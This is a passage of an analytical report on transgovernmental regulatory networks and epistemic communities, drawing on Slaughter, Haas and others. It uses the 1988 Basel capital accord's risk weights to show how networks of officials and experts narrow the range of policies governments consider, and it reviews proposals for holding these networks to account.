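# Transgovernmental Networks and Epistemic Communities: How Regulators and Experts Set the Limits of Acceptable Policy

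## What transgovernmental networks and epistemic communities are

Transgovernmental networks are groups of officials from different countries who regulate the same field and deal with one another directly. Epistemic communities are groups of experts who share an understanding of a problem and of what governments should do about it. Both play a large part in international regulation, in fields such as banking, public health, climate and, lately, advanced AI. Their agreements affect which policies governments consider workable.

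In September 2002, for example, competition authorities, the agencies that review mergers and pursue cartels, met in Naples for the first conference of the International Competition Network. They discussed how to review a merger that falls under the laws of several countries and how an authority can advocate for competition. American officials had promoted an informal network over a treaty because, as Slaughter (2004) explains in *A New World Order*, American antitrust policy differed so much from that of major trading partners that the United States had a lot to lose in treaty talks. Competition treaties also had a poor record. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* dates the first big failure to the Havana Charter of 1947, which would have set up a global competition regime. By about 2003 the network had members from more than 65 states.

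### Networks of officials

Keohane and Nye (1974) named such dealings "transgovernmental relations" in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*. They objected to treating each state as a single actor, because governments consist of departments and agencies that often have different aims and whose staff know their counterparts abroad. They defined transgovernmental relations as direct dealings between such parts of different governments, "not controlled or closely guided by the policies of cabinets or chief executives". A bank supervisor who carries a minister's fixed instructions to a meeting is therefore doing diplomacy. She takes part in transgovernmental relations, however, when she and a foreign colleague settle how to inspect a bank that operates in both countries, and her minister hears of it later or not at all.

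Keohane and Nye distinguished two main forms, policy coordination and coalition building (summarised in Baker 2007, *Participation in the Deliberative Spaces of the Global Financial Architecture*). In policy coordination, officials make policy easier to carry out where their superiors have given them no direction. *The Real New World Order* (Slaughter 1997) describes an arrangement that fits this definition, in which antitrust officials at the US Department of Justice and the European Commission alert one another to violations on the understanding that the authority responsible will act. In coalition building, like-minded agencies in different countries join forces against other departments at home. Slaughter's book gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which kept aviation standards out of trade negotiations by working with aviation regulators abroad. Coordination often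 leads to coalitions. Officials who meet repeatedly may become colleagues and friends, particularly if they share a profession, and some come to see themselves as members of the international group as well as servants of their own state.

The word "network" came into general use later and also describes structure. Van Osch (2022), in *Accountability in transgovernmental networks*, quotes a 2002 definition by the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who stressed loose ties between peers that grow out of frequent contact, with little formal negotiation and little supervision by foreign ministries. Van Osch adds that, unlike most international organisations, transgovernmental networks do not rest on a treaty. Their members are all government bodies, whereas transnational networks may include companies.

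Slaughter sorts networks by what they do, and her three types have become a common starting point:

- Information networks let members trade ideas and experience. At an annual conference of utilities regulators, one participant carried two notebooks, one for the techniques that colleagues already used and one for new ideas. The usual product of such exchanges is a code of best practice, a way of regulating that the network recommends to all its members as proven or professionally sound.
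- Enforcement networks help members to apply the laws they already have. Interpol, which had 179 member police agencies when Slaughter wrote, issues wanted notices and runs a search service around the clock.
- Harmonisation networks work to make national rules the same, often under a trade agreement. American and European regulators, for instance, have cooperated in writing international aviation standards.

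The types overlap a good deal, since regulators who enforce or harmonise rules also swap information. Slaughter also defines networks more broadly than Keohane and Nye did, including judges, legislators and even summits of heads of government. Baker complains that her usage loses the precision of the 1974 definition. He has a point, since that definition excludes networks controlled by chief executives, and a summit of heads of government can hardly meet it. But the three types classify networks by function, so they apply just as well to the narrower set.

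This report returns often to four bodies that fit the narrower set or come close to it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors to agree common standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) does similar work for securities regulators, seeking consensus on rules that its members can then have enacted at home. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 group of rich democracies created in 1989, sets standards for national laws and programmes against money laundering. The International Competition Network gives competition authorities a forum to compare their procedures and make them more alike.

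### Communities of experts

The idea of an epistemic community addresses how governments work out what they want when they do not understand the problem. The political scientist Peter Haas had already applied it to pollution control in the Mediterranean when he set it out in full in 1992, in a special issue of the journal *International Organization* that he edited. His *Introduction* to the issue (Haas, 1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" within it. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they have four things in common. The scientists who pressed for protection of the ozone layer, one of the cases in the special issue, illustrate them.

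1. Members share principled beliefs, that is, values that give them a reason to act. Here, that governments ought to protect people from avoidable harm to the atmosphere.
2. They share causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what would relieve it. Here, that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial gases, destroy ozone.
3. They share notions of validity, meaning internal standards for weighing evidence. Here, the standards of atmospheric science.
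4. They share a policy enterprise, a set of practices directed at the problem in the conviction that human welfare will gain. Here, the effort to restrict the gases.

In Haas's account, such a group begins to gain influence when ministers are uncertain. Facing a complicated problem, often after a crisis has upset their routines, they cannot tell which policy serves their country or even themselves. They turn to specialists, who explain causes and likely consequences, help them see where their interests lie, propose policies and may rule out some options. The specialists' advice is always an interpretation that reflects their own values. If members of the community take up posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis that brought them in.

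Many other groups advise governments, and Haas drew up a chart to distinguish them. One half crosses causal beliefs with principled beliefs, and the other crosses the state of a group's knowledge with its interests, by which Haas means a common policy enterprise. The two halves combine as follows.

| Group | Causal beliefs | Principled beliefs | Knowledge base | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Shared | Shared | Consensual | Shared |
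| Disciplines and professions | Shared | Not shared | Consensual | Not shared |
| Interest groups and social movements | Not shared | Shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Bureaucratic coalitions | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Legislators and bureaucratic agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

Economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community, because they share methods but want different things from governments. Keynesian economists, who also agree on what policy should achieve, may form an epistemic community. Bureaucracies, in Haas's view, work largely to preserve their missions and budgets, though an epistemic community may well place its members inside them. In disputes over whaling, he separates the cetologists, who study whales, from the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists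 who lobbied against it. The cetologists differ from the other two groups in how they would respond to evidence against their views. Haas argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on.

Researchers have seldom applied this demanding standard. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 articles, chapters and books across 54 disciplines that cite Haas's introduction, and found that few of them identify a community by its four shared elements. Most use the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who give advice. This is partly because the standard is hard to apply. To establish what experts believe, a researcher has to get access to them, interview or survey them, and read their papers and conference proceedings, and experts do not always advertise their values.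 A claim that an "epistemic community" brought about a policy therefore needs checking, because the researcher may have shown only that the people involved were experts and took part, not that they agreed on causes and on what counts as evidence.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, proposes the most thorough revision of the concept. She asks how strong an epistemic community is, whereas Haas's followers had mostly asked whether one existed, and she hypothesizes that a more cohesive community will persuade more people. She judges cohesion by how the profession selects and trains its members, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. Her examples include senior military officials in the European Union. When their capitals give them firm instructions that conflict with an existing consensus,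 they often send deputies to read the instructions out instead of attending the meeting themselves.

Cross also loosens three limits that readers had placed on the idea. She argues that uncertainty is the normal condition of international politics, so experts do not have to wait for a crisis. Members can work inside government, where they have easier access to decisions. They also do not have to be scientists. Haas had already said this, but later studies kept focusing on scientists, and Cross adds diplomats, judges, bankers and military officers.

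Cross's revision makes the concept of an epistemic community far more useful for studying regulators, but somewhat less precise. Officials can have similar training, meet often and like one another, yet disagree about what causes bank failures. Keohane and Nye had already noticed such fellowship among officials, without assuming that it meant they shared knowledge. Cross still counts shared judgement and principled beliefs among the features of an epistemic community, but a researcher who measured only cohesion could easily mistake a close-knit committee for one.

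A transgovernmental network can contain an epistemic community, consult one, or do neither. The Basel Committee would contain one if the supervisors who draft its capital rules all believed that thin capital makes banks fail, accepted the same sort of evidence for this, thought it their duty to protect the public from such failures, and wanted a common minimum for that reason. If the supervisors were unsure and called in a group of economists who shared these beliefs, the committee would be consulting an epistemic community. If they settled on a minimum only because each wanted to stop foreign banks from undercutting domestic ones, the committee would lack an epistemic community but would still be a transgovernmental network.

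Scholars disagree about which of these descriptions fits the real committee. Cross lists central bankers among the epistemic communities of the 1992 special issue. Haas, who edited the issue, wrote more carefully that the study of banking regulators highlighted how they differed from the epistemic communities in the other cases. His reading deserves more weight because he was applying his own criteria. It also means that a successful agreement among regulators does not prove that shared knowledge produced it.

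### Soft law and legitimacy

Networks of officials mostly make soft law, meaning standards that governments are expected to follow but that have no legal force. In 1988, for example, central bankers from the major financial powers, acting through the Basel Committee, adopted capital requirements for all the banks under their supervision. Slaughter wrote in her 1997 article that the committee decided by consensus and could not formally bind anyone, yet its members put its decisions into effect at home. Officials could also cite the committee's authority when arguing for domestic action.

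Regulators also use an informal instrument called a memorandum of understanding, which sets out how two or more agencies will work together. It is not a treaty, and neither heads of government nor legislatures negotiate or sign it, but it can still lead to legislation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has signed many such memoranda with regulators abroad. If a foreign agency lacks the powers that the arrangement calls for, the commission generally asks it to obtain them from its legislature, a practice that IOSCO recommends. According to Slaughter, officials can only inform and persuade one another within the network, but those who are persuaded can then use whatever coercive powers they have under their own country's law.

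Rules made this way raise the question of legitimacy, the right to govern, because the officials who agree on them work abroad with little guidance from the governments they serve. People judge legitimacy in at least three ways. Input legitimacy depends on who has a say. For the 1988 capital rules, this includes which countries' officials took part and whether anyone represented the borrowers and depositors whom the rules would affect. Procedural legitimacy, which some scholars call throughput legitimacy, depends on how the decision was made, including whether the officials published drafts, gave reasons and answered objections. Output legitimacy depends on results, in this case whether banks became safer and what burdens the rules placed on everyone else.

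A body can do well on one kind of legitimacy and badly on another. A small committee of able supervisors might produce excellent rules that most of the world had no part in making, while a conference open to every country might follow fair procedures and produce nothing useful. A single practice can also affect more than one kind of legitimacy. Public consultation adds to input legitimacy if it brings in people who had no voice before, and to procedural legitimacy if officials have to reply to the comments.

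## How sharing best practice narrows the range of policies considered

A government that wants safer banks can cap a bank's total lending at a fixed multiple of its capital, bar banks from risky lines of business, break up the largest banks, or require more capital against riskier loans. The Basel Committee's 1988 accord took the last approach. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review of the evidence written for the committee, reports that some 100 countries had adopted the accord within about a decade. Although the accord was not binding, a finance ministry that preferred another approach now had to explain why.

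The limits of acceptable policy separate the options that officials and experts treat as viable from those they dismiss without full consideration. Networks shift these limits mostly as a by-product of comparing experiences and agreeing on what works.

Haas described in 1992 how experts shorten the list of policies from which ministers choose, by explaining which alternatives will fail, based on their understanding of the causes. He quoted the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Haas also drew on Herbert Simon's work on how organisations decide. Simon argued that organisations search only until they find an option that is good enough, which he called "satisficing", rather than comparing every possible option. Experts who set the bounds of such a search are, in Haas's phrase, "delimiting the options", and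 nobody evaluates the options outside those bounds. Ministers still make the final choice, though Haas thought that experts could influence that as well.

### How options drop out

The process starts when uncertainty leads ministers to consult experts. Haas, following the political scientist Alexander George, defines uncertainty as a lack of either information about the situation or the general knowledge needed to predict what each course of action would do. At best, decision makers can list the possible outcomes but can't say how probable each one is. Governments have also taken on more tasks that require specialist knowledge. Haas cites a count of about 850 ministries in 70 independent countries around 1950, and 2,500 in 140 countries by 1975.

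Scholars disagree about how far ministers defer to experts. Some expect ministers to follow any credible technical advice, while others expect them to follow only advice that serves aims they already had. Experts have less influence under the second view, but they still have some because, as Haas points out, experts whom a minister calls in to justify a decision may steer policy in a direction the minister had not planned.

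A network affects who gives the advice. The Basel Committee of 1988 consisted of central bankers and supervisors from twelve countries, so they framed bank safety as supervisors see it. Baker found a similar pattern in the reform of global financial rules in the 1990s. Finance ministers usually wanted to push one or two issues, while their officials dominated the preparation of the agenda and did the detailed work between meetings. David Dodge, governor of the Bank of Canada, remarked that participants talked as equals because many had similar backgrounds and understood the issues similarly. This similarity makes discussion quick and well informed, but it also makes participants less likely to ask whether they are working on the right problem.

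The group's tests of validity then determine what counts as evidence. Haas observes that these tests, along with professional credentials, keep outsiders from joining an epistemic community and limit their influence on the wider debate. Bank supervisors, for example, trust records of past losses. The 1988 accord treats home mortgages leniently on the ground that they had a very low record of loss in most countries. A farmers' association complaining that villages were losing access to credit would have had no such record to offer, and its complaint would have concerned a harm other than bank losses.

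Regulators rule out policy options mainly through causal claims. The accord, the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), compares two ways of judging whether a bank has enough capital. A gearing ratio measures capital against all the bank's assets regardless of risk, while a risk-weighted ratio counts risky assets in full and safe ones at a discount. The committee preferred risk weights because they allow fairer comparison between countries with different banking systems, make it easier to include guarantees and other commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet, and do not deter banks from holding safe assets that are easy to sell. The last reason is a causal claim. If a bank needs as much capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan, it has an incentive to drop the bond, which pays less.

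The argument is good, but it does not show that a gearing ratio would fail to keep banks safe. The committee nevertheless classed other methods as "supplementary". An option can also drop out of consideration with even less argument. Haas notes that members of an epistemic community share aversions as well as aims, and are reluctant to invoke policies that rest on explanations they do not accept. They may not mention such policies at all.

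### Why the label "best practice" carries weight

The network then writes down what is left as best practice. Bernstein and van der Ven (2017), in *Best practices in global governance*, treat this as a distinct way of governing because it bases a claim to authority on existing practice. A ministry with a new idea has to argue that it will work, whereas a network recommending a best practice can point to a country, company or agency where it seems to be working. A sceptical government then has to show that its own circumstances are different.

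Sharing best practice favours policies that already exist, because an untried policy cannot qualify as a best practice, however promising it is. Slaughter's utilities regulator carried two notebooks, and only the one for techniques already in use could have yielded a best practice. "Best" also means only the best of the practices that the network compared, for a purpose that its members had in mind.

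Bernstein and van der Ven argue that the neutral sound of "best practice" is misleading, because political actors deliberately construct best practices to steer others towards ends they want. They consider the method a pragmatic way to govern a field in which authority is scattered among many bodies, but one that can hide power and political agendas. Porter (2000), in *The G-7, the Financial Stability Forum, the G-20...*, explains that the neutral wording works because people tend to regard technical questions as non-political and as matters for experts alone. A minister may look incompetent for rejecting best practice, even though rejecting another government's preference would be an exercise of sovereignty.

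### Why departures become costly

Once a code exists, officials from other countries can assess a government's rules against it, a process called peer review. The European Union relies on this in its "open method of coordination", a way for member states to align policy without binding law. Arrowsmith (2004) describes the method's focus on identifying and spreading best practice through mutual learning and peer review. Mutual learning can widen a government's options by introducing it to policies it had never considered. Peer review narrows them when reviewers work from a checklist, because a country that reaches the same goal by another route will then appear to have a gap in its rules.

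Rankings let people outside the network make the comparison too. Broome and colleagues, in *Bad Science*, report that more than 200 new global benchmarks (measures that compare performance, usually that of countries) appeared between 2000 and 2015, at least 40 of them from international organisations. Broome and Quirk (2015), in *Governing the world at a distance*, argue that benchmarks "neutralise" and "universalise" values, making a contestable aim look like a plain measure of how well a country is doing.

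Investors also put pressure on governments. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, governments and international bodies produced twelve codes and standards, which Baker describes as designed to increase market scrutiny of national policies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitored the codes on fiscal and monetary transparency and on economic data, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) monitored corporate governance, and the Basel Committee and IOSCO monitored banking and securities. A lender who knew nothing about a country's banking law could now ask whether that law met the code.

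The capital accord may have worked in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a common measure helped financial markets put pressure on banks that were short of capital. Major banks in the Group of Ten, the rich countries behind the accord, raised their average capital ratio from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The researchers could not establish how much of this increase was due to supervisors and how much to investors. Some networks go further and blacklist countries that do not comply.

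Baker, following the political scientist Tony Porter, argues that more than 40 years of collaboration among central banks, finance ministries and regulators produced research and institutions that strongly influence which outcomes officials consider viable. To count as viable, a proposal almost always has to build on that research and the resulting consensus. Baker calls this path dependence, meaning that early choices make some later choices easier and others harder. It helps explain results that nobody would predict from the relative power of the states involved.

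Porter (2003), in *Technical collaboration and political conflict in the emerging regime for international financial regulation*, traces the effect to the technical systems that international institutions deal with. These systems are embedded in material things, depend on their own past in complicated ways, and have technical authority. Capital rules fit this description well because banks build them into their accounts and software, supervisors collect years of data in the categories the rules created, and later studies of bank safety use those data.

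A reformer who wants to change one risk weight can draw on a large body of evidence, while one who wants to abolish risk weights has to start almost from scratch. Cornford (2000) noted in *The Basle Committee's Proposals for Revised Capital Standards* that the Basel Committee's proposals for revising the accord left room for keeping the 1988 rules in modified form. Regulators were still arguing about risk weights in 2024. The claim that past deliberation shuts out other approaches is difficult to test, however, because options that nobody examined leave few traces.

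### The 8% rule

The 1988 accord shows how much a technical table can settle. A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its owners and can absorb losses before depositors suffer. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision asked international banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. At least half of it had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. For a single loan the rule comes to this:

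capital needed = size of loan × risk weight × 8%

For a loan of 100, the four main weights give the following results.

| Risk weight | Typical borrower | Weighted amount | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Central government of an OECD country | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | Bank in an OECD country | 20 | 1.6 |
| 50% | Household with a mortgage on its home | 50 | 4 |
| 100% | Private company, or a government outside the OECD that borrows in foreign currency | 100 | 8 |

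The table also shows how much a bank could lend with a given amount of capital. With capital of 8, it could lend 100 to companies, 200 to home buyers or 500 to banks in OECD countries. This rule set no limit on lending to OECD governments.

The weights also affect interest rates. If 100 of capital costs a bank 10 a year more than 100 of deposits, the capital behind a loan of 100 adds 0.8 a year to the cost of lending to a company, 0.4 for a mortgage, 0.16 for an OECD bank and nothing for an OECD government. For the bank to earn the same, a company would have to pay 0.4 percentage points more in interest than a home buyer who was equally likely to repay.

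The sharpest distinctions were between countries. A $100 loan to the government of Turkey, an OECD member, normally required no capital, while the same loan to the government of Singapore, a non-member, required $8. For loans to banks outside the OECD, the requirement depended on the time left to run. A $100 loan required $1.60 of capital if it had a year or less left and $8 if it had longer, so lenders had a reason to keep these loans short.

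The committee wanted to reflect transfer risk, the danger that a borrower cannot obtain the foreign currency to repay. It had consulted on whether to favour only domestic borrowers, treating all foreign countries alike, or to favour a group of countries with high credit standing. Banks and banking associations in the Group of Ten overwhelmingly preferred the second option, arguing correctly that transfer risk varied greatly between countries. But the committee said the most important argument was that European Community members had committed themselves to treating claims on one another's governments and banks in the same way, so a line between domestic and foreign borrowers would have applied unevenly. European policy therefore influenced the choice a good deal, as did evidence about who repays.

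The table did not forbid any loan, and national authorities could demand more capital. The committee acknowledged that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements" and warned banks not to substitute them for commercial judgement when setting prices. Even so, the percentages in the annex made credit more expensive for companies than for home buyers, a choice that a legislature would have had to defend in public.

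The effect of this tilt is disputed. A New Zealand paper on bank capital, carried by the financial news site interest.co.nz (2024), concludes from domestic and international evidence that risk weights have little effect on the supply and price of credit compared with other factors. This fits the arithmetic above, where the largest gap is 0.8 percentage points, well below the difference in interest rates between a sound borrower and a doubtful one.

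The same paper shows how the framework directs later debate. It advises against lowering risk weights to encourage lending to particular sectors, because this would do little for credit and could make the financial system less resilient. It suggests government guarantees instead, since a guarantee reduces the lender's actual risk and so lowers the risk weight. Under the 1988 rules, the capital requirement on a loan of 100 to a company already fell from 8 to zero if an OECD government guaranteed the loan. A government can still help small firms, but regulators find it easiest to accept an option that works through the table of risk weights.

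### Four kinds of limit

People who call a policy "not viable" may mean any of four things, and a reformer needs to know which one it is.

They may mean that it would not work. The committee's belief that a gearing ratio discourages banks from holding safe assets is a limit of feasibility. It rests on a claim about cause and effect, which evidence about how banks behave could overturn.

They may mean that no serious professional would propose it. Nigel Wicks, a former senior British finance official at G7 meetings, recalled that participants spoke the language of economics and finance, and usually made political points in those terms too. They tested positions against one another, he wrote, "within certain normative parameters". A delegate whose voters disliked foreign investors would have had to present that dislike as a concern about financial stability. Baker stresses that argument could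 still change minds within these bounds, even those of American officials. After the Asian crisis, the United States stopped urging countries to free capital movements as broadly and quickly as possible, and accepted that they should first meet certain conditions, such as efficient bank supervision. This was a real concession about when and how to liberalise, but the aim of liberalising stayed in place.

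Difficulty in measuring risks also limits which policies regulators consider. Broome and Quirk (2015), in *The politics of numbers*, describe how benchmarks simplify complex phenomena into numbers. The accord also had to simplify, and it dealt mainly with credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision named several other dangers, including changes in interest rates and the concentration of lending on a few borrowers, but did not standardise their treatment. It would consider a control on interest rate risk if someone developed a satisfactory way to measure it. Under the accord, a bank with ten loans of 100 to a single property company needed capital of 80, the same as a bank with ten such loans to unrelated firms, although the second bank was plainly safer.

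Banks learned to exploit gaps in the measure. According to Jackson and colleagues, the ten largest American bank holding companies had about $200 billion of non-mortgage securitisations outstanding in March 1998. In a securitisation, a bank packages loans and sells them to investors, which can reduce its required capital by more than its risk. Banks also had other motives for these deals, so the total overstates how much they securitised to avoid capital requirements. The review found too little research to judge whether banks had also moved into riskier loans within each risk weight.

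Finally, a policy may be workable, respectable and measurable and still break the standard. A footnote to the accord records that one member country felt strongly that the 50% weight should also cover other loans secured by mortgages on domestic property, provided that the loan was no more than 60% of the property's value under strict legal rules. The other members disagreed, so a supervisor who applied the lower weight to those loans would not have complied with the accord, whatever the merits of the idea. Compliance limits of this sort often rule out only policies looser than the standard. Another member, which thought that only core capital should count, was free to impose that stricter test at home.

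### Narrowing as good advice

Much of the purpose of expert advice is to rule out bad options. Ministers cannot investigate every proposal, and Haas warns that without expert help they risk choices that ignore the links between problems and give too little weight to the future. A finance ministry loses nothing, for example, if it never considers letting banks inflate their capital by swapping shares. Suppose that two banks each issue shares worth 10 and buy one another's. Both can now report an extra 10 of capital, but no outside money has come in and the pair can absorb no more losses than before. The Basel Committee's members agreed not to permit such swaps when banks design them to inflate their capital.

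A harder case in the same part of the accord is whether supervisors should deduct all of a bank's holdings in other banks from its capital. Some members thought they should, because these holdings could spread trouble quickly from one bank to the next. The committee as a whole declined to make this a general policy because it thought this could impede "significant and desirable changes" in the structure of national banking systems. Arithmetic is enough to dismiss the share swap, but the committee had to weigh the danger of contagion against a view of how banking ought to develop before it could reject the full deduction. A country with a different view could reasonably have decided otherwise, and the accord left it free to do so.

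Haas held that experts' beliefs can become more accurate as they test and revise them, but that consensual knowledge is still only accepted belief, not necessarily true. He also noted that policy on technical matters still has political effects, since it helps decide who gets what and at whose expense. The case for letting experts narrow the options is therefore strong for the share swap and much weaker for the OECD line. Transfer risk did differ between countries, but OECD membership was a crude guide to it, and governments outside the OECD had to bear the consequences.

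## The case for networks as a way to govern across borders

Slaughter, an American scholar of international law, thinks networks are better than the other ways of governing across borders. If she is right, it is easier to accept that experts narrow a government's options. Money, pollution and criminals cross borders, while a national regulator's powers mostly stop there. A world government could act everywhere, but national officials would never give up their powers to it, and Slaughter does not want so much power in one place. Governments could instead share the work among international organisations, companies and campaign groups, but that would leave public policy to experts, enthusiasts and business people, none of whom answer to voters. Slaughter calls this a trilemma because someone has to exercise authority across borders, without a central power, and still answer to the public.

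Slaughter proposes using the officials whom countries already have. A securities regulator has legal powers at home and superiors who can hold her to account. She and her counterparts abroad can work together directly to pursue a fraud that runs through several countries, and they can act quickly because they don't need a treaty or a new layer of government. In *The Power and Legitimacy of Government Networks*, Slaughter (2004) gives the example of a shipment of missiles from North Korea to Yemen. The United States concluded that international law gave it no authority to stop the shipment, so it turned to law enforcement agencies in different countries to coordinate the use of their own criminal laws abroad.

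### How networks are meant to work

Officials in a network can only persuade one another. Slaughter argues that persuasion would be enough, partly because credible information is scarce even when information is plentiful. For example, a regulator writing her country's first rules on insider trading will hear from many consultants, but if a worldwide body of regulators recommends a rule, she can adopt it and defend the choice to her superiors.

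The World Bank's guidelines on procurement, the buying of goods and services for public projects, show how far such guidance can spread. The Bank wrote them for its own use and later advised a United Nations commission on a model law, which more than 20 countries have drawn on for their legislation. But information alone does not explain this spread, because the Bank also wrote the guidelines into every loan agreement, which gave borrowers a financial reason to get used to them.

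Reputation also helps keep members to common rules. The founders of the Basel Committee limited each member to two representatives, and the group met four times a year. Members watched one another and applied peer pressure. Slaughter compares such groups to the sheep farmers and diamond merchants studied by legal scholars, who keep to common rules without formal law. She concedes that the comparison has limits. A merchant can stop dealing with a cheat, but a regulator who distrusts a neighbouring country's finance ministry has no other finance ministry there to deal with. Governments are also reluctant to censure one another, let alone expel a member.

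She therefore puts more hope in conditions for admission. A network could ask candidates to meet standards of honesty and competence, and its members could train and monitor them in the meantime. It could support a country's honest courts even if the rest of the government was corrupt. She also expects professional socialisation, in which officials come to hold themselves to their profession's standards, partly because colleagues are watching. Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, recalled that judges under apartheid were more willing to assert their independence when observers from the American Bar Association attended their trials.

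Networks also help agencies that lack staff or experience. When Slaughter wrote, the US Environmental Protection Agency offered foreign regulators more than 20 courses, and the Securities and Exchange Commission trained hundreds of securities regulators a year. The American agencies had an interest in this because a capable foreign regulator with similar laws extends their reach. Trainees learned American methods, and one securities regulator spoke of spreading a "regulatory gospel".

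Best practice tends to narrow options, but Slaughter thinks that networks also make "informed divergence" possible. Suppose that American judges learn at a conference that nearly all their foreign colleagues allow bans on hate speech. They can go on protecting such speech and explain which features of American law and history justify the exception. The country then differs by choice instead of by accident. A supreme court can do this without much risk, but a small finance ministry that relies on foreign lenders may find the same choice expensive, however good its reasons are.

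Slaughter admitted that nobody yet had good evidence of how far national rules had converged, or of whether networks had caused the convergence. Her account of how networks work therefore offers plausible mechanisms with examples, but does not show how often they succeed.

### How experts can change what a government wants

Haas makes the bolder claim that experts can change what a government believes its interests are. He assumes that governments try to reduce uncertainty as well as to gain power and wealth. A government that changes its mind may then persuade others.

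If a country exports chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that destroy ozone, its ministers will want to keep selling them as long as they see only a useful product. Once atmospheric scientists convince them that the gases expose their own citizens to harm, the ministers have a reason to want a limit in every country, because a ban in one would not protect the ozone layer. The country is no richer or more powerful than before, but it now wants an agreement it would have opposed. Haas adds that the institutions experts help create can sustain cooperation even after the powerful states behind it have lost the strength to compel others.

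In *Learning to Learn*, Haas and Haas (1995) say that policymakers learn when they revise their aims in light of "consensual knowledge", an account of causes and effects that the relevant professionals generally accept. An organisation that only adapts changes its routines but not its beliefs about causes. If a farm programme failed and its managers asked for a bigger budget, they would be adapting. They would be learning if they concluded that farming, water use and population growth were parts of one problem and redesigned the programme to match.

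Both works set firm limits to the claim. Haas and Haas found that learning is rare and requires the support of a coalition of powerful states; a majority of weak states is not enough. Haas had already accepted that how much experts achieve depends heavily on the international distribution of power. In the special issue he edited, a study of British and American economic planning after the Second World War found that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from the main political fights. Experts therefore have the most room to influence policy where powerful governments are unsure and have not yet committed themselves.

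Expert consensus does not last, either. Haas and Haas expected an international order based on it to stay stable for perhaps a decade. If they are right, governments should reopen the limits that experts set on policy about once a decade, but risk weights for bank loans have lasted much longer.

### Who holds the officials to account

Critics often say that networks are unaccountable, and Slaughter responds by asking to whom they should be accountable. Each official answers to a national public, but the network affects people in many countries, and a rule that suits one public may hurt another. She also points out that many democracies deliberately keep central bankers out of politics, and asks why they should face tighter political control when they work with colleagues abroad. The comparison is reasonable, but a legislature that gives its central bank independence at home has not necessarily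 agreed to whatever the bank arranges in Basel.

Slaughter (2001), in *The Accountability of Government Networks*, argues that officials who write codes of best practice have power because other officials are looking for guidance they can trust. She therefore rejects the defence that networks are mere "talking shops". The seriousness of the accountability problem depends partly on how a network began. Legislatures have usually approved the treaty behind a network that works inside an international organisation. Heads of government who set up a network by executive agreement may be trying to get round their legislatures. Networks that regulators start themselves, above all the Basel Committee, attract the most suspicion.

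Slaughter's remedies treat foreign work as part of an official's normal job. In the United States, she wants congressional committees to make every agency report its foreign contacts and the purpose and result of each. She would also collect information on which interest groups get access to these dealings. Publishing documents is not enough, since people who do not know what is going on cannot tell which documents to ask for, so each network would have a central website linking to its members' sites. Legislators would also form their own networks to monitor the regulators. Members of several parliaments had already begun to do this for the World Bank, holding their first conference in May 2000.

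### Five norms for networks

These remedies mostly concern what officials owe their own citizens. To cover what they owe other countries, Slaughter proposes five norms.

Global deliberative equality means that everyone affected by a decision is entitled to take part in the discussion, directly or through a representative. Under this norm, a network would set clear membership criteria and admit every agency that met them. Members would have an equal chance to shape the agenda and challenge proposals. Slaughter names the Basel Committee as a prime example of an exclusive network, and Baker has since used the norm to criticise networks in finance. Slaughter's version is fairly lenient, since the criteria may include a level of economic development, so a poor country could be excluded and still be affected by the network's rules.

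Under the norm of legitimate difference, regulators would presume that a foreign rule is acceptable even when it differs from their own, and could reject it only if it offended their country's constitutional values. This is a weaker commitment than mutual recognition, under which European Union member states accept all of one another's rules in a given field. Slaughter expects the norm to encourage codes of best practice that each country adapts for itself. In peer review, it would prevent assessors from treating every departure from a code as a defect.

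Comity traditionally means deferring to another country's official acts. Positive comity turns that deference into a duty to cooperate. Its model is a 1991 agreement under which American and European antitrust officials could ask each other to take up a case. Critics doubted that any government would prosecute its own citizens for the benefit of foreigners, so Slaughter's general version asks for less. Before an agency acts on a matter in which another country has a significant interest, it must notify and consult its counterpart there, wait for an answer, and then report its decision.

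Checks and balances would let other institutions resist a network. A national court could refuse to cooperate with a foreign one, for example. Slaughter also imagines legislators from several countries issuing a code of best practice for securities markets to compete with the regulators' code. The two groups would probably disagree about which practices were best, and for whom. Of the five norms, this one would do the most to preserve governments' choice of policies, because a government that rejected the regulators' advice could point to a respectable alternative.

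Subsidiarity, a principle of European Union law, holds that authorities should take decisions as close to the citizen as possible. Under this principle, anyone who wanted to give a task to an international body would have to show that national agencies could not manage it, even by working together.

A sceptic can fairly call these norms aspirations, since no court would enforce them as a set. Slaughter wants them to be informal because a global constitution would suggest a global government. She replies that their exact content matters less than having some principles as "benchmarks" for measuring accountability. She also wrote that "we cannot know until we try" how well networks would perform in the larger role she planned for them.

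Publishing a network's membership criteria is only a partial answer. A regulator whom the network turns away can then show that it broke its own rules, but she still needs someone with the power to act. In *The Global Governance Crisis*, Slaughter (2006) had herself become more cautious about networks. She wrote that they could not provide legitimate and effective global governance on their own, because they lacked transparency and rich countries dominated them. She now wanted to combine them with traditional institutions such as the United Nations.

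### Delegation in ordinary democracies

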